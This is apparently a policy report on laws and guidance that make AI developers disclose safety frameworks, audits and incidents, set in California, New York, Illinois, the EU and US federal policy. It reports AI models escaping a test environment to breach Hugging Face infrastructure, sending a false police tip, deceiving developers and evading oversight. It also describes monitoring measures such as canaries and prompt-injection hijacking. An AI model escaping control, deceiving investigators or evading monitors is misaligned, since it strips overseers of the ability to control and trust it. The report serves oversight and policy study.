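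People who already think the risk is high enough to justify acting want the restriction first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until developers can build it safely and using verification to enforce the delay. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would cost the industry money. Stopping large-scale research altogether would require less transparency than slowing it. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, inspectors would have to count computers and visit sites but would not need to see the research.

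The commenter who wanted security clearances had little hope for monitoring of any kind. This commenter puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98% if leading companies continue roughly as they have, and calls watching the companies and applying pressure "not much of a plan". The commenter also thinks that companies publishing more will not persuade people who are still sceptical after twenty years of AI progress. For someone this certain, almost no evidence could justify leaving AI unrestricted, so transparency is useful only if it persuades other people to support a ban.

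The METR staff member wants more evidence and describes in Planned Obsolescence how hard it is to get. For a public report on the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems, METR had to explain in advance how each question related to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the full information. A friend compared this to auditing a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. The staff member concedes that total transparency would be very hard to achieve, because it would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and expects to work toward a more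 limited system of outside audits.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* also reports a fear that AI development will move too fast for companies to prepare safeguards. Disclosure would then reveal a danger too late to reduce it, though it might still be the only way for outsiders to know whether companies were responding adequately.

### The first step to licensing

Other critics object that transparency will lead to licensing, and some of its supporters present it as a starting point. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* calls its proposal a "practical first step" that could help policymakers decide whether to regulate further. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting rules to build governments' capacity to regulate without creating significant barriers to innovation.

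The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules as a sequence of steps that looks like a list. The blueprint's main requirements include comparable transparency reports, outside audits and conditions on sales to the government. Under such a scheme, a report that a company first wrote to inform the public could become part of a test that the company has to pass.

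Narayanan and Kapoor also fear a slide into licensing, but one that starts with nonproliferation. In 2026 they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. They argue that to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, a government would have to license releases and restrict open weights, and might then control the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

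After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making online. The version that became law applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The American government restricted encryption software until court rulings and executive action reversed most of the controls. By contrast, terrorism with dynamite contributed to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance. These cases suggest that government restrictions and surveillance can expand, but that courts and legislators sometimes stop them.

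Whether disclosure leads to tighter restrictions depends largely on whether officials can use it to block a release. Ball and Kokotajlo's safety cases would not need approval. Hendrycks and colleagues want much more restriction, but they still doubt that licensing suits AI safeguards, because best practice may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would make developers presumptively liable for part of the harm from catastrophic misuse of their models.

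Refusing disclosure could also lead to licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures. A frightened legislature with little information is unlikely to write careful rules. A company that fears licensing therefore has a reason to accept disclosure, unless it expects the disclosures to make it look bad.

Another objection is that a reporting duty takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This would spare start-ups and suits people who mainly fear what the largest companies might build in secret. It suits Narayanan and Kapoor less well, because many of the harms that concern them come from ordinary products, such as hospital software,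 whose makers may never train a frontier model. Covering those products would bring more small firms under the rules.

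## Laws that make AI developers publish what they know

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is a disclosure mandate, meaning that it legally requires companies to publish or file specified information. It sets thresholds so that its heaviest duties fall on rich companies that train the largest models, rather than on small companies. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of it.

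State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In the meantime, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Singer and colleagues to applying such laws, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. SB 53 as passed relies much more on trusting companies than on checking what they claim.

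### Who has to disclose

The act covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big corporation can qualify.

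Most of the duties, and the civil penalty, apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained a model above the threshold, but sells nothing, does not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. It must publish a transparency report only when it releases the model to others. It must report critical safety incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. This is close to the case that worried Ball and Kokotajlo, in which only a company's insiders know about a powerful system. The act's whistleblower rules still protect the laboratory's safety staff.

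The thresholds will also become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and each year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions so that they still identify developers at the frontier. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the act will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. A company knows how much computing it plans to use, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. Revenue is easier to check, at least when a company publishes accounts, but it is a poor guide to what the company is building. Singer and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

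### What the company has to write

The act's disclosures about danger cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. This excludes thousands of small frauds, or a faulty hospital tool that harms patients one at a time, because no single incident is large enough. The act therefore leaves out much of what Narayanan and Kapoor most want to know.

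The definition also leaves out the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion writes the idea of marginal risk into law. A developer therefore cannot excuse a model that explains how to make a pathogen by pointing out that a rival's model explains it too.

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The act lets the company decide what to say about each subject, but the company must then comply with what it wrote, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. No one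 has to approve the framework or its revisions, and the company may change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The second document is a transparency report, which any frontier developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company, which is roughly what a product page contains. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can include this information in a system card, which many companies already publish with a model. Because the report may appear on the day of release,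 readers may have no time to raise objections first.

A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. But a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. This partly answers the complaint that a company could run a powerful model for months before outsiders learned of it, since a few officials will learn of the model if the company has assessed the risk.

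### Who reads it, and what happens if it is false

The public can read the framework and the transparency reports. The internal-use summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency. Companies can find its confidential portal on the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

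The act requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents but does not require it to review the summaries. The office may forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and from January 2027 it must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of incidents. Neither provision mentions the summaries, so the office could receive an alarming one without clear instructions on what to do next. Nothing in the act lets it order a company to change course.

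Companies may black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it.

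To bring such a case, the attorney general has to learn that a statement was false, and the people most likely to know work for the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or to use a contract to prevent such disclosures. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses.

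California's new act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a colleague alter test results can still report a violation under the state's general whistleblower statute. But if the engineer thinks a model is dangerous and the company has broken no rule, the new act offers no protection. This gap is serious because the act leaves companies to write most of the rules themselves.

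### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July. Both use California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk, but they give companies 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents, while California allows 15 days. The other main differences are in how much control each state has over what it receives.

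| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Framework | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject | How the company "approaches" each subject |
| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or on a schedule the company specifies | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
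| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Registration is New York's main addition. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. The requirement is a little like the licensing that critics of transparency fear, because a company may not operate without filing, but the filing does not depend on whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, according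 to the National Law Review, or $365,000 over a year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's Department of Financial Services can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In California, a comparable change would generally need a new law. The companies pay for the New York office that administers the act. A new state centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks, The Paypers reports.

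The federal government could still displace many of these state requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and all three state laws would let a company meet a sufficiently strict federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own. Illinois would accept the substitute only if the federal rules also required independent audits. So far, though, more states are copying the model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition to state regulation, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

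### Formal requests in the European Union

European regulators can decide what information to request from AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, must also assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and on August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

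One set of requests covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. The AI Office told them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

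Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information the office wants, set a deadline and warn of fines. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Businesses that build on someone else's model can also file complaints, which gives the office information that the model's developer does not control.

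The requests show that disclosure mandates in general need an official who checks whether companies have published. More than 30 companies had not produced a document that the law already required. To calculate a compliance rate, we would also need the number of companies that owed a summary.

### What a reader can learn from the documents

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for about a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The first yearly totals of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. Even without those totals, one can work out what a truthful report does not show.

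A company that tests whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon decides what level of help counts as dangerous, which test to use and how hard to push the model, and then writes a summary. It may truthfully report that the model falls below its threshold. Another company may set a lower threshold, use a harder test and report that its model crossed the line. The second model could be the safer of the two, but a reader with only the summaries could not tell. The attorney general has no case against either company, because neither has made a false statement.

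The penalties make this worse in one respect, because they give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, but SB 53 sets no minimum for how demanding the framework must be. A company that promises a particular test before every release is liable if it skips the test once, whereas a breach is hard to prove if it promised only "appropriate" testing. New York discourages vagueness by requiring companies to describe their practices "in detail", and Singer and colleagues single out the detail of frameworks as another early choice for California. More detail makes a promise easier to check, but it also reveals more to rivals and attackers, which gives the company more reason to redact.

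The earlier worked example gives a rough value for weak reports. If the risk has a 10% chance of being serious, and companies' own assessments catch a fifth of serious cases with no false alarms, a report without a warning lowers that chance only to about 8%, which is little reassurance. The reports are still worth 1.6 in the example's units, because any warning can be believed. That is about half the value of the monitor that caught half of serious cases, and the reports cost the state very little.

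Supporters of the laws can fairly say that frameworks are useful for more than informing the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, which puts them all under the same duty whether or not they meant it. The National Law Review's advice on the RAISE Act tells companies to assign someone to each commitment and to keep evidence of how assessments influenced decisions. Those records may never become public, but investigators could ask for them after an accident. Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

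### Outside verification

Outside audits are an obvious remedy when a company chooses and grades its own tests, and legislators tried several times to require them. Wiener's SB 1047 originally included outside audits. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly describes a draft that would have required yearly audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final version of SB 53 left the audits out, and New York's legislature removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act.

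Illinois is the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between auditor and company and forbids the company to tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material departures, assess internal controls and name the people who did the work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It must also give the state the redacted copy.

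The audit covers the duties in the act's section on frameworks, which include following the company's own framework and not misleading the public about risk. An auditor could therefore catch a company that skipped a test it had promised or misreported the result. The act does not clearly make the auditor responsible for judging whether the test was any good, so a company that strictly follows a weak framework could pass.

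Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that qualified auditors will be scarce. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the Illinois act requires. The first audits are not due until 2028.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. In September 2026 the governor signed AB 1405, which sets up a public register of auditors, and SB 813, which creates a higher tier called independent verification organisations. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. They may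 not review their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the client company.

Neither law requires AI companies to buy audits, but an audit might help a company defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The briefing notes that the meaning of this phrase is unclear. A careful company might buy an audit in case it helps, but a careless one, which the public has more reason to want audited, might decide against it for fear that a bad report would help plaintiffs.

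Even when a company is willing to be audited, choosing and paying its own auditor creates a problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the work continues. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes the remark and reports what an expert panel recommended to the governor in November 2026. The panel wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

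The panel's proposals also address the weakness of company-written frameworks. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. With a common minimum, an auditor could find that a framework is inadequate, not just that the company followed it. Writing that minimum now faces the evidence dilemma, though standards for how to run and report a test seem safer to fix early than standards for what result is acceptable.

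Dean Ball and Stephen Casper, who approach AI regulation quite differently, both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies. Finding enough independent assessors may be harder than finding support for outside assessment. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had gone to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, while Ball, one of its advisers, had joined OpenAI.

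None of the November proposals is law. The California legislature returns on December 7, 2026. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through on the proposals.

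## Rules for reporting AI incidents to governments

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so it depends less than a framework or an audit on what the company thought to look for. Before officials can learn from an event, someone has to notice it and decide that it meets a legal definition. The company then has a set time to file a report, and someone has to investigate and pass on the lessons. The process can fail at any of these steps.

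In the United States, most of this process is new or voluntary. When CNA surveyed the law in September 2026, no federal statute generally required AI developers to report dangerous model behaviour. Older rules cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no breach and no harm to investors or customers, may not have to report it to anyone.

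### Noticing the event

The developer usually has the best chance of noticing an incident because it holds the records of what its model did, but this can still take months. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the tip went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. These figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

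A legal deadline does little to shorten such delays, because it starts only when the company learns of the incident. If the law had covered the Philadelphia tip, officials would have received a report by day 87 under a 15-day deadline and by day 75 under a 72-hour deadline. Cutting the deadline by 80% would have cut the total delay by about 14%.

A deadline that starts on discovery also gives a company some reason not to look for incidents. California and New York partly correct for this by requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, though each company decides how much monitoring to promise.

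In October 2026, three federal agencies published more detailed, voluntary guidance on monitoring, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026). The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. The document uses "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and to keep AI agents away from the logs. They also advise developers to plant "canaries", traps that reveal an agent outside its permitted area, and to test their monitors by attacking them.

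People outside an AI company are sometimes the first to notice an incident. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own public statements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. A business that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was, so GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. California and New York both let members of the public file reports, but a victim can do so only after recognising that AI was involved.

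The rules don't cover some incidents, even if someone notices them quickly. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm using a model below the 10^26 threshold, no frontier developer would have to report it, and the model's maker might never find out. Matias and Zhang want New York to judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and to require reports from the other companies involved in deploying it.

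### Deciding whether it counts

California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

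A serious event can fall outside all four. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. GovAI reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe.

The EU defines incidents more broadly. Its AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A model that gives a patient lethal medical advice could qualify, even if no one lost control of it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show they comply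 with the act, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act made that breach reportable but may not cover future ones.

A separate EU duty requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI tools for hiring, credit scoring and medicine, to report to national market surveillance authorities instead of the AI Office. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's draft guidance on these reports, published in September 2025, treats harm as indirect when, for example, a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

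NIST, the NSA and CISA define a control incident by what the agent did, whether or not it hurt anyone. The agent must have taken significant "uninstructed" actions that compromised the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's measures for human oversight. Such an incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident by this definition. The agencies also define a control near-miss, an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is further from harm than an ordinary near miss, because a control incident may itself be harmless. An agent that escapes its test environment and damages nothing has caused a control incident, while one that tries to escape and fails has probably caused a control near-miss.

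It can be hard to tell whether an agent acted without instructions. The agencies count a hijacked agent as instructed, for instance when an attacker hides commands in a web page that the agent reads. The TechRadar piece objects that this leaves out a large class of failures in deployed agents. The agencies have a reason to separate hijacking from unprompted actions, since hijacking calls for better defences against attackers, while an agent that exceeds its task unprompted may need different training. But a developer may not know the cause until it has investigated, so a rule that made reporting depend on the cause would let companies delay the report until the investigation ended.

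GovAI recommends that mandatory rules cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The main argument is that if reporting is required only after a death or injury, the evidence arrives when part of the loss has already occurred, which made it less valuable in the earlier worked example. Hoefer adds that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows only what failed on one occasion.

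*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had already defined incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. It also noted that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident was. The federal definitions may help create one. A lawyer writing in National Law Review (*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*) expects the definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

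### Starting the clock and filing the report

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours.

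The EU sets reporting deadlines by severity. Under the code of practice, a company has 2 days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. For high-risk systems, the AI Act sets deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days.

| Rules | What counts | Who reports | Deadline | What becomes public |
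|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury after loss of control or after theft of or tampering with weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
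| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Model providers | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No routine publication |
| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The same harms, without the code's addition | System providers | 2 to 15 days | No routine publication |
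| US federal guidance, voluntary | Control incidents and near-misses | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | None for voluntary reports | What the developer chooses to share, as early as feasible |
| White House task force's demand | Incidents involving developers' models | AI developers | Immediately | Undecided |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill | Dangerous capabilities, evasion of oversight, theft of weights | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | 7 days | No public register; Congress hears of the gravest cases |

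Suppose an agent running on a frontier model escapes its operator's control and shuts down a hospital's network, and a patient dies. New York would require a report within 3 days and California within 15. If the hospital were in the EU, a developer that had signed the code would have 10 days because of the death, or 2 if the disruption was serious and irreversible. A publicly traded developer might also have to tell its investors. The developer would have to complete a different form and apply a different legal test for each recipient while still trying to stop the agent.

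Short deadlines produce first reports with little detail, so the rules for later reports matter as much as the rules for first ones. In New York, a developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to, although the state office can write regulations requiring information after an incident. Signatories of the EU code must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Without a similar duty, New York could be left with only early guesses about what happened.

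### Investigating

A report filed on the third day may not explain why the model misbehaved, so someone has to investigate further. Neither state's act requires an independent investigation, and GovAI notes the same gap in the EU. The voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that the company involved does not decide what investigators may examine.

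AI incidents are harder to investigate because a system may behave differently when the same situation is rerun. NIST heard this at a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A company that notices an event 72 days late may by then have trained the model further or deleted the logs. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must keep.

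Such a list might include what the federal guidance says developers should preserve: the model's weights, saved versions from partway through training, the test environment, the logs and any actions that the system blocked, as far as an investigation needs them. Keeping all this may conflict with privacy rules that tell companies to hold less data. The National Law Review article advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident, and a statutory list would resolve part of it for them.

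Investigators cannot rely on the model's own account. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, gives it incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The federal agencies recommend having people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. Records on the victim's side may be the best evidence. The TechRadar piece advises businesses to keep their own system logs out of an agent's reach and to treat the agent's description of events as an unverified claim.

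Governments also need staff to handle incident reports. In September 2026 New York announced the first full-time hire for the office that will receive them, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the state's financial regulator were already helping, and the office expected to hire more people. An office of that size can log reports and ask questions, but would struggle to reconstruct what an agent did over several weeks of training.

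### Passing on the lessons

An investigation can prevent similar incidents only if people who can fix the problem learn what it found. New York's first yearly summary is not due until January 2028, so its legislators might wait a year to read about an incident from January 2027. Both states anonymise their summaries. Because only a few companies train frontier models, officials may have to hide a company's identity by removing details that other developers would need to check their own systems for the same flaw.

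GovAI would require developers to plan how to fix each failure and would have someone check that they do. The lessons would then go to the rest of the industry. Under the federal guidance, the developer tests a fix by replaying the agent's recorded actions to check that the strengthened controls would have caught them. The guidance also tells developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with them.

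Companies can exchange lessons without involving a government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how companies were using the agreement. The public also has no way to know whether companies are keeping to such an agreement.

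### Demands from Washington

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer points out that the task force is looking at a wider range of events than the joint guidance covers, including jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. The process does not yet define an incident, so developers have to guess which events to report.

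Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks. Developers of those models would have seven days to report theft of model weights, a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, evidence that a model can speed up the development of stronger AI, and certain dangerous abilities. They would add details as they learned more. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious cases, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

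Moran's bill covers much of what the California definition leaves out, because it covers what a model can do or has tried to do. It also selects models by capability, which avoids relying on a computing threshold that becomes outdated. But it leaves the detailed thresholds to Commerce, and such rules can take years. For example, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the rule to implement it in 2024 and sent the final version to the White House in October 2026, where it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had complained about the cost, scope and overlap with other rules.

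Other proposals would require reporting through government purchasing. A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to notify it within 72 hours of anything that poses an acute national security risk. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill would cover contracts worth at least $100 million in total.

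Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. The next Congress could take them up again. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory reporting to Congress might win a supermajority, which could override a presidential veto. He considers this less certain than support for better security at AI companies.

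### Candor and liability

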